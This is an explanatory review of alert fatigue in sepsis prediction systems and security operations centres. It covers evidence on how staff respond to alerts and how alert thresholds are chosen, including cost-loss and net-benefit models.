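Some deployments sped up treatment without clearly saving lives. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care at two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced the model. An interruptive alert prompted nurses to call a team meeting about the patient. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance.

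The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114). The drop was not statistically significant, but with so few deaths the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Only about one visit in 300 involved sepsis, so even an excellent model would have produced mostly false alerts.

A cluster-randomised trial in Thailand had a similar result. According to the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour when the hospital used a learned alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the review's 11 studies of learned models looked at real-world results. Only COMPOSER and TREWS showed significant benefits for patients.

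Staff in Duke University Hospital's emergency department used a machine-learning model called Sepsis Watch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system improved compliance with sepsis treatment targets. But the paper gives compliance rates only from before the hospital introduced the system, such as 62% for antibiotics within three hours, so these figures can't show whether compliance improved.

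AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that staff across Yale's health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from Epic's model, which fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023. That is about 460 alerts a day, compared with about eight a day from COMPOSER in San Diego. Yale then adopted a different tool, eCART, and nurses completed its checks for over 90% of the patients it flagged.

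AgileMD sells eCART, so it had a reason to pick unflattering numbers for Epic. The two percentages also measure different things. A doctor might treat a patient without clicking to acknowledge the alert, while completing eCART's checks was part of nurses' jobs and Yale tracked whether they did. Mirugwe attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. Fatigue is plausible at that volume of alerts, but neither an acknowledgement rate nor an override rate can establish it.

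Of the researchers cited here, only Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) asked clinicians directly about fatigue, in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. In 2022 they surveyed trainee doctors at a Penn State hospital about a rule-based alert that popped up whenever somebody opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 50 (62.5%) said it appeared so often that it caused alert fatigue, and only 18 found it helpful.

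Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and the most annoyed may have been the most likely to reply. The questionnaire also combined "excessive alerting" and "alert fatigue" in a single option, so the results don't distinguish trainees who disliked the alerts from those who had stopped paying attention to them. The reasons trainees gave are more informative. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment guide unhelpful, three-quarters said it appeared for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and over two-thirds said it appeared for patients already receiving treatment.

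Some of the burden was avoidable. A doctor could mute the alert temporarily by recording why the patient didn't need treatment, but the screen didn't show this option, and 36 of the 80 didn't know they could do it. Nurses also contacted a third of them about the same alert. When Hijjawi and Ssentongo asked the 67 critics about a plan to switch the alert off temporarily, 59 were in favour and one was against.

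## What happens to alerts in security operations centres?

Most alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) do not come from a successful attack, but often the software was not wrong to raise them. At one US research centre, about half of the alerts had a legitimate explanation, more than a quarter came from attacks that failed, and about one in 13,000 came from an attack that succeeded. It is much less clear how often analysts ignore true alerts, because the main studies did not record what analysts did with each one. Analysts stop unwanted alerts by adding exceptions to the rules that produce them. In a large public collection of rules, most of these exceptions stayed in place for years.

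### From detection tool to investigation

In many SOCs, analysts work in tiers. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how first-line (Tier 1) analysts escalate a case to Tier 2 if it is outside their responsibilities or beyond their skills. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems the attacker has reached, and may then block some traffic, deactivate an account, keep watching for more evidence or escalate again. Large organisations may have further tiers, for example to hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed. Other SOCs have no tiers, and each analyst is expected to be able to handle a case alone.

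*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines the first judgement an analyst makes, which is whether an alert is true. That judgement depends heavily on knowing what is normal for the organisation. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another analyst learned to look up clients' working hours, because a network that goes silent on a Friday may belong to a company in Dubai that is closed that day.

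Analysts who work for an outside provider often know less about the client's network than in-house analysts do, and have less power to act. One said that their team could notify the client but could not shut down any communications. An engineer at another provider said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm, so they sent many to the client. The client then has to identify the false ones.

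An analyst can also reach the right decision for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases built from that SOC's own alarms. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time whether an alarm was true, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. The 83% is less impressive than it looks because four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan or an unstable wireless connection, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. Poor explanations matter because the next tier of analysts or the client may rely on them, and because an analyst who misunderstands an alert may later change the wrong rule to stop it.

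### What set off the alerts at one centre?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115,617,526 alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The supercomputing centre has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. The alerts came from Zeek, a network monitoring program, between April 2018 and July 2022. The security operations centre also received alerts from other tools, so its total number of alerts was higher.

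Yang and colleagues report that a security operations centre averaged 134,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. Daily counts varied far more than these averages. The first period included a wave of scanning by a network of hijacked devices, and the centre had better-tuned rules during the second.

By the second period, the centre also had a system that dealt with 45% of alerts by automatically blocking the addresses behind them, which left about 13,800 alerts a day. If all nine team members had worked an eight-hour shift every day on alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. The students in Layman and Roden's experiment took about that long to judge a simple login alert. A team of nine can't investigate that many alerts, however motivated its members are.

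For the second period, Yang and colleagues also worked out what had caused the alerts:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers reviewed each type of alert with two of the centre's analysts to identify benign triggers, which are correct alerts with a legitimate explanation. They counted only clear cases, so 49% is a minimum. About 2.7 million benign triggers came from outside companies that the centre had asked to test its security. Another 1.4 million arose mainly because the centre hosts websites for partner organisations, which can look like a sign of a compromised machine.

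The benign triggers included about 2.55 million messages that Zeek had failed to log something, which few people would call security alerts. Without these messages, benign triggers would make up about 38% of the remaining alerts.

Poor record-keeping made benign triggers harder to recognise. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

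The 0.01% figure depends mostly on how many alerts a single attack set off. All 1,114 alerts in that row came from three attacks, and one of them produced 1,101. Without that attack, the share would have been about one alert in 1.1 million. The figure could also be too low, since the unknown alerts may include attacks that nobody noticed.

The number of alerts depends on how the software groups events. Zeek reports a scan of many machines as one alert. When the researchers counted each targeted machine separately, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million. Grouping the same events differently would change both the apparent workload and the share of true alerts.

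### Did the alerts reveal the attacks?

Between 2018 and 2022 the centre recorded 11 successful attacks. Zeek's alerts revealed seven, and the centre learned of the other four from users or other sources. In three of these four, the attacker had only stolen a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails, which left little for a network monitor to detect. Fewer false alarms would not have helped with the four attacks, because none of them triggered a relevant alert.

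The logs for two of the seven attacks that Zeek revealed are incomplete. In the other five, relevant alerts were usually a tiny part of the day's total:

| Attack | Relevant alerts | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account used for scanning | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown flaw, followed by scanning | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open port used to attack others | 12 | 17,946 |
| Database break-in, followed by scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 |
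| Cryptocurrency mining from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 |

In the mining case, a single alert among almost 25,000 led to the discovery. The centre had written a rule for this behaviour after Zeek missed an earlier mining attack. A large number of alerts therefore does not always hide a true one, at least if the true alert is unusual and specific.

However, these results can't show how often analysts ignore true alerts. The records include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so if analysts dismissed every alert about an intruder and nobody noticed the damage, that attack would not be among the 11. Yang and colleagues also did not track which alerts analysts opened or dismissed, so their study has no equivalent of a hospital's override rate.

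The database break-in shows how hard it is to tell whether fatigue caused a delay. The attacker got in at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, and the first alert about the compromised server came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. Fatigue could explain the delay of almost three and a half hours, but so could the time of day, because the SOC has fewer people working at night. In 20 years of its attack records, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while most discoveries came during working hours, most often between 8 and 10 in the morning.

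The same attacker had also scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, setting off five alerts. Analysts had little reason to single out this attacker at the time, because the centre identified about 721,000 attacking addresses in the second period, most of them active for only one day.

### Do analysts see false positives as a problem?

Interview studies seem to disagree about what happens to alerts in security operations centres (SOCs). Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff and found that 14 agreed their tools often produced false positives, while two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. They then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst who said that 99% of alarms were false positives but that the team still had to look at them.

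In the survey, one respondent estimated, without measuring, that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat. Another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. They write in their introduction that no interviewee considered false positives a major issue, but their detailed results include three who did. More interviewees complained that the SOC could not see everything on the organisation's network.

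Benign triggers explain part of the disagreement. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but many companies knowingly keep old versions, so it produces a large number of alerts that nobody will act on. Some analysts would call these false positives because there is nothing to do, while others would say the detections are correct.

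At the Illinois centre, this choice of words would give very different false alert rates for the same alerts. The rate would be about 99.99% if every alert without a successful attack behind it counted as false, but at most 24% if only the software's mistakes did, because failed attacks and benign triggers account for the rest.

Still, the definitions in the two studies do not fit this explanation well. Alahmadi and colleagues' survey described a false positive as detecting a security event when there was none, which seems to exclude many benign triggers. Kokulu and colleagues defined it as marking legitimate activity as malicious, which would include many of them. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore found more concern despite using the narrower definition. Respondents may not have kept to either definition, but something else probably contributed too.

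One likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. False positives can be frequent without being a major problem, especially if staff can remove the cause. All of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees adjusted their systems to deal with false positives, and one manager said their team was "pretty good" at it.

Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed more people who worked for outside providers (ten of 21, including the analyst who gave the 99% figure) than Kokulu and colleagues did (five of 18). Providers' staff often lack the local knowledge they need to dismiss an alert quickly. Both studies used small samples recruited largely through personal contacts, so neither can show how common a view is across the industry.

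Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts' distrust was selective. One interviewee had little respect for tools that gave no usable reason for an alert. Others valued alarms that combined several sources, particularly those their own team had designed for the organisation. This looks more like distrust of particular tools than a general loss of attention, but the evidence is what analysts said, not records of how they responded to alerts.

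### Why survey figures on ignored alerts are unreliable

Papers on alert fatigue often open with alarming statistics. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents to sort alerts, cites a report by Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, as evidence of extreme alert volumes and many false positives. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives a typical figure of over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false. It adds that some studies put the false share at 60–80%, citing the paper that introduced NoDoze, a tool for ranking alerts. Companies and researchers who offer a remedy have a reason to choose figures that make the problem look large.

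These numbers are inconsistent with each other and with the Illinois measurements. A rate of 17,000 alerts a week is about 2,400 a day, roughly a tenth of what the Illinois centre received even in its quieter period. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some reported over 100,000. Alert volumes vary so much that it means little to speak of a typical SOC.

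A rough estimate can also gain authority as other papers repeat it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) write in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that analysts describe false-positive rates approaching 99%, citing Alahmadi and colleagues. A reader could easily take this for a common view among analysts, but the figure came from one lead analyst's remark.

The share of alerts that are false differs from the share that analysts ignore. Some surveys ask about ignored alerts, but people can't accurately count alerts they never opened. Respondents may also understand the question differently. One may count only alerts that nobody looked at, while another includes alerts that an analyst closed after a quick glance or that software handled alone. At the Illinois centre, a survey could have counted 45% of alerts as "never investigated" even though the blocking system had responded to them.

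Survey results also depend on who responds. In Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, half of the analysts but only 10% of the managers criticised their SOC's performance measures. One analyst thought management used the number of events to make the SOC seem to be improving.

To find out how often analysts ignore true alerts, a SOC would have to start with confirmed attacks, find the alerts they set off, and check its logs to see what happened to each one. Even this would leave out attacks that nobody discovered.

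### Was the Target breach caused by alert fatigue?

The best-known case of unheeded security alerts is the 2013 breach at Target, a large US retailer. Thieves stole the financial and personal information of up to 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from FireEye a few months earlier. NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* reports that Target's security team in Bangalore received alerts from the system on 30 November and sent them to headquarters in Minneapolis, which did not act immediately. The attackers then installed another version of their malware, which set off more alerts on 2 December, but Target did not act on the second warning either. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed Target's security staff, outside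 researchers and police. According to Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014), the interviewees agreed that the FireEye system had worked well, but none could explain why nobody acted on the warnings.

The Target breach is good evidence that detecting an attack is not enough to stop it, but much weaker evidence of alert fatigue. In a statement quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*, Target said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If that is accurate, somebody looked at the warning and misjudged it, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had too little information.

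Researchers have nevertheless used the breach to illustrate the dangers of too many alerts. *CORTEX* presents it as an example of a team overwhelmed by noise, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Kokulu and colleagues say only that the main SOC failed to act "for unknown reasons", which fits the evidence better.

To establish fatigue, investigators would need to know how many similar alerts the Minneapolis team had been getting, how many were false, and whether the team had once responded better. The Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) quotes Target's spokeswoman as saying that a "vast number of technical events" take place and are logged each week. But most logged events never become alerts, so we can't infer from this how many warnings anyone had to read. The FireEye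 system was also fairly new, so staff had had little time to tire of it in particular, although they may already have been tired of alerts from other tools.

There are other possible explanations. NAFCU, a trade association for US credit unions, described a document alleging that Target delayed its response because of Cyber Monday, a major day for online sales. The document also claimed that Target had frozen changes to its systems over the busiest shopping months, making it harder to adjust security. The Senate report did not settle these allegations because, according to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014), it analysed information that others had already reported.

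False alarms could have contributed to the Target breach by making staff distrust automation, even if alert fatigue played no part. The FireEye system could delete malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched this function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid such automation because false alarms have made them distrust it, and because a wrong deletion could disrupt the business. If Target's staff had the same reasons, their distrust had led them to disable a safeguard before the attack began.

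### Changing the rule instead of ignoring the alert

When an analyst keeps getting the same useless alert, the usual compromise between dismissing it each time and deleting the rule is to add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in certain circumstances. Deleting the rule is often too drastic. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had a client that sold a product called something like a "drop table", and every sale set off an alert because attackers use the same words as a database command. The rule was crude, but the analyst felt unable to switch it off, presumably because it might also catch a real attack.

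Each exclusion reduces the number of alerts but may also hide a true one. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that they could eliminate every false positive but would then "miss some of the true positives".

SOCs can see the benefit of making a noisy detection rule quieter much more easily than the harm, because staff deal with its alerts every day but may never discover an attack that the quieter rule missed. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage rules for detecting network attacks. The interviewees judged rules mainly by how many alerts and false positives they produced, and had hardly any way to learn about attacks the rules had missed.

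Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured what happens to exclusions over time in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules written in the Sigma format. Security specialists from many organisations contribute to the collection, and its version history records every change since late 2016. The researchers compared successive versions of each rule and counted an exclusion as added when the new version expanded the rule's exceptions without also adding something new to detect.

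Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection doesn't explain the increase.

Most exclusions also lasted, with an estimated 86.7% still in place three years after maintainers added them. This is a survival estimate, so it can include exclusions too recent to have been followed for the full three years. About three-quarters of withdrawals came in the first year.

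Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually reconsider a rule when it produces an alert, and an excluded event produces none. The early timing of withdrawals fits this explanation, but the study did not test it.

An exclusion that stays for years may also be sensible, for example if it covers a backup program that the organisation still uses. The researchers could not tell which exclusions were mistakes, because that depends on the networks where people use the rules. They found no evidence that maintainers withdrew an exclusion sooner when no other rule in the collection covered the same attack technique. Only 71 exclusions were in that group, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

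The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not classify 27 of them. Of the revisions she or he could classify, the software had labelled some as added exclusions, and 83% of those labels were correct. The ratio of additions to withdrawals should be more reliable than either count, because similar errors affect both.

SigmaHQ also differs from a SOC in that its maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, while a SOC adjusts rules for its own network and might review them more or less often. But organisations that copy the public rules get their exclusions too, including ones for software they have never used. This can leave gaps in coverage that nobody at the organisation chose or knows about.

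Exclusions also make the effects of alert burden harder to measure. A dismissed alert usually leaves a record that somebody can check later, but an exclusion prevents the alert from being generated, so there is nothing to review. A SOC that adds many exclusions will therefore appear to ignore fewer alerts, even if some of those it removed were true.

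## Where should the alert threshold be set?

The standard answer is to raise an alert whenever the expected benefit of acting on it outweighs the expected harm of a needless one. For a serious danger, this gives a low threshold and many false alarms. But the calculation assumes that people respond equally well at every threshold. If they respond less when more alerts are false, lowering the threshold can mean that fewer patients are treated, even though the system flags more of the people who need treatment. The best threshold also differs between hospitals and changes over time, so copying one from another hospital is risky.

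### Weighing needless alerts against missed cases

Suppose a case has a probability p of being dangerous. Call the cost of a needless alert C and the net benefit of acting on a true one B. An alert then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is greater when:

p > C / (C + B)

If acting on a true alert does ten times as much good as a needless alert does harm, the threshold should be a risk of 1/11, or about 9%. If it does 100 times as much good, the threshold should be about 1%. A patient just above a 1% threshold is almost certainly fine, but an alert is still justified. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is set badly.

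Pauker and Kassirer introduced the rule in 1975 to help doctors decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't have the disease. The formula is the same except for the letter H. They add that doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice.

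An alert usually calls for a check, which has fewer downsides than treatment, so the threshold for an alert should be lower than the threshold for treatment. Pauker and Kassirer similarly set one threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

The benefit depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug does more good than harm only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

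An interruption also does more harm at some moments than at others. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) describes software that estimated how critical each incoming email was and calculated the net value of telling the user about it, taking the user's attention into account.

The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of cases scored at 10% turn out to be dangerous. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every score by ten would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would then appear to have a 4% risk, and might decide against a biopsy.

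Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the rule to security alerts in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.0909, and simulated analysts who escalated every alert above it. The weighted total of errors was far lower than when the simulated analysts used a threshold of 0.7 on uncalibrated scores. The assumptions nearly guarantee this result, since a lower threshold misses fewer attacks and each miss counts tenfold. No human analysts took part, so the simulation could not show whether people would keep escalating alerts at such a low threshold.

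### ROC curves and net benefit

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a system's sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases it flags, against the share of harmless cases it flags at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. The area under the curve (AUROC) gives no guidance on which threshold to choose.

Take 10,000 patients, of whom 300 (3%) have a dangerous condition, and two possible thresholds for the same system:

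| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| True alerts | 240 | 180 |
| False alerts | 1,940 | 485 |
| All alerts | 2,180 | 665 |
| PPV | 11% | 27% |

Moving from Threshold B to Threshold A raises sensitivity by 20 percentage points, and raises the share of patients without the condition who get flagged by 15 points. Because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 32 to 1, the move adds 1,455 false alerts and only 60 true ones. The trade looks good on the ROC curve because the curve plots rates, which don't reflect this imbalance. Threshold A is better only if the benefit of acting on one true alert outweighs the harm of about 24 false ones.

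Net benefit puts true and false alerts on a single scale:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is C/B, the cost of a needless alert divided by the benefit of acting on a true one. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate. To find w, they ask for the lowest probability of disease at which acting would be worthwhile, called the threshold probability, and convert it to odds. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

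For the 10,000 patients, the net benefit of each policy, measured in true alerts, is:

| Threshold probability | Threshold A | Threshold B | Alert for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 170 | 102 |
| 10% | 24 | 126 | −778 |

Threshold A is better for somebody who would act on a 2% risk, and Threshold B is better for somebody who would act only at 10%. The better choice changes from A to B at about 4%. A decision curve plots the same calculation over a range of threshold probabilities, so people with different priorities can each find the best policy for them.

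### When staff can handle only so many alerts

The usual net benefit formula counts each alert separately, as if staff could always deal with one more. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, instead calculate a "realized net benefit", which counts only the benefit a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. If a model recommends patients for intensive care and only three beds are free, flagging more patients achieves much less than the usual formula suggests. A hospital that can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm.

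*Constraint Migration* (2026) works out a similar limit for security teams. As the number of alerts rises, analysts investigate more true alerts until they run out of time. After that, the number of true alerts they investigate levels off if the false-alarm share stays the same, and falls if that share grows, as it usually does when somebody lowers the threshold.

Suppose staff can investigate only 665 alerts from the example. At Threshold B, they investigate all of them and find 180 patients with the condition. At Threshold A, they get to fewer than a third of the alerts and, if they pick them at random, find about 73. Starting with the highest scores would avoid this loss, since the top 665 are the same alerts that Threshold B produces. Staff can do that with a worklist, but not when alerts appear one at a time, because they don't know whether a more urgent one is about to arrive.

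Many common methods for choosing a threshold don't account for capacity. For example, a hospital might require a minimum sensitivity and then pick the threshold with the best specificity. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) calls such thresholds "prediction-based" and notes that they stay fixed when operating conditions change.

*From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In the paper's illustration, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, making 120 scores. If it flags 5% of them, staff get six alerts a day, and with a PPV of 20% about five of those are false. If the team will accept only two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be true, the model can flag no more than 1.7% of scores. This limits the burden on staff but not the number of patients the model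 misses, so the team also needs to know the sensitivity at that threshold.

### What if people respond less at a lower threshold?

The comparison of Thresholds A and B has so far assumed that staff act on the same share of alerts at both. If they acted on half of the true alerts, they would treat 120 patients at Threshold A and 90 at Threshold B. Threshold A would also catch more cases at any other shared response rate.

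But Threshold A produces more than three times as many alerts, and a smaller share of them are true. It leads to more treated patients only if its response rate is more than 75% (180/240) of Threshold B's.

Suppose that staff respond in proportion to PPV, as most people did in the probability-matching experiment. If the response rate equals the PPV, they act on 11% of alerts at Threshold A and 27% at Threshold B:

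| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition whom staff treat | 26 | 49 |
| Needless responses | 214 | 131 |

Threshold A, the lower one, flags a third more patients in danger than Threshold B, but staff treat only about half as many. They also respond to more false alarms. Threshold A would lose its advantage even if response rates fell much less steeply as PPV declined. If they varied only with the cube root of PPV, Threshold A's response rate would be 74% of Threshold B's, and the two thresholds would lead to almost the same number of treated patients.

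It is unclear which threshold would do better in a real hospital. Among the Los Angeles doctors who saw a depression alert, those who had recently received the most alerts responded less than half as often as those who had received a moderate number. If hospital staff responded the same way, Threshold A would do much worse. But in the chemical plant experiments, when an alarm was quick to check, students checked nearly all of them at a PPV of 0.1. Staff who behaved like those students would treat more patients at Threshold A, with about 25 extra alerts for each extra patient.

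The relevant response rate is the one for true alerts, which may differ from the overall rate if staff can tell at a glance that some alerts are false. The 60 extra patients whom Threshold A catches also have lower scores than the rest, so their alerts may be easier to dismiss. Some patients would also get treatment without an alert. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which studied models for end-of-life care, accounted for this and used observed rates of action on true and false positives instead of assuming that clinicians follow every alert.

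A low response rate can justify a higher threshold even if the rate is the same at every threshold. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, modelled an authority that decides whether to order people out of a building. The order has a cost, such as police time, whether or not anybody leaves. If people leave, the authority also bears the cost of their lost work. Suppose that each of these costs is 1 when everyone leaves, and that a full evacuation avoids harm worth 100 if the threat is real. When everyone obeys, the authority should order an evacuation if the probability of a threat is above 2%. When half obey, the threshold rises to 3%, and when a tenth obey, it rises to 11%. Similarly, a pop-up that a doctor closes without reading interrupts the doctor and helps nobody.

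### A formal model of false-alarm intolerance

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated the best threshold for weather warnings when people comply less as false alarms become more common. They begin with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to a cry costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries might be false. But this calculation assumes that the villagers always come, and in the fable they stopped after two or three false alarms.

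The 10% is the cost–loss ratio, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. It equals C/(C + B), because B, the benefit of acting on a true warning, is the loss avoided minus the cost of acting.

In the simplest version of their model, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 1 are equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold. If acting costs almost nothing, the standard rule gives a threshold near zero, but hardly anyone would respond to those warnings. To prevent the most losses, the forecaster has to maximise the share of people who comply (t, the threshold) multiplied by the share of events that come with a warning (1 − t²). This product is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. At that threshold, 58% of people comply and two-thirds of events come with a warning, so the warnings prevent about 38% of losses.

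Roulston and Smith then made the model more flexible by letting compliance equal t^λ, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone complies at every threshold. They also allowed confident forecasts to be rarer than doubtful ones.

With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, the adjustment helped most when λ was about 0.2 and confident forecasts were common. The best threshold was then about 30%, instead of the standard rule's 1%. By the model's formula, raising the threshold to this level increases compliance from 40% to 79%, still provides a warning for 91% of events, and cuts expected costs by more than half.

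The saving was under 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were so intolerant of false alarms that they responded only to near-certain warnings. Sepsis models may be closer to this case, since most of their alerts are false. The saving also shrinks as acting becomes more expensive, to at most about 30% at a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 and very little at 0.5.

#### How well supported is the response curve?

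The response curve has little direct support. Roulston and Smith chose it for its simplicity and call the real relationship "poorly understood". They note that 58% is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. That threshold seems too high by the standard rule. This is weak evidence, because the Met Office may have had other reasons for its choice. In the fuller model, a 60% threshold for rare weather would also imply very intolerant users, for whom the higher threshold saves almost nothing.

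The simplest curve also assumes less compliance than probability matching, in which people comply at a rate equal to the PPV. When forecasts of every probability are equally common, about half of all warnings are true even with a threshold close to zero, yet the curve assumes that almost nobody complies. With probability matching, the best threshold for a very cheap action would be 33%, not 58%, and raising it from zero to 33% would increase the share of losses prevented only from 50% to 59%. Both assumptions support a threshold above the standard rule, but how far above depends heavily on the compliance curve, which nobody has measured well.

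A single curve may not exist. Whether people could check an alarm made a large difference in the chemical plant experiments, and explanations may matter too. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, but this does not extend to repeated false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that compliance may depend on recent false alarms and on what a person's neighbours are doing, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

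Sawada and colleagues simulated flood warnings in which trust rose after a correct warning and fell after a false alarm or a missed flood. When acting on a warning cost nothing, the best threshold was near zero in a version of the model without trust, but relatively high in the version with trust, because each false alarm left people less prepared for the next real flood. Trust made less difference where floods were frequent, since the authorities had many chances to regain it. These results show how a cry-wolf effect would change the best threshold, but they are not evidence that the effect exists, because Sawada and colleagues built it into the model.

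Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let people choose their own thresholds. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports that earlier studies found people decide better with probabilities than with a single best guess, though not as well as they could. A hospital can display a probability next to each patient's name, but someone still has to choose the probability at which an alert interrupts a nurse.

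### Why one hospital's threshold may not suit another

Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which the second Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems. The answer ranged from 14 to 37:

| Health system | Score needed | Specificity | Patients flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.88 | 15% |
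| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.94 | 8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.96 | 5% |

At Emory's threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Michigan's threshold would have given Emory's staff more alerts than they needed to catch 60% of their sepsis cases. Even with each threshold set locally, Michigan had to flag nearly four times as large a share of its patients as MetroHealth did to catch the same share of cases.

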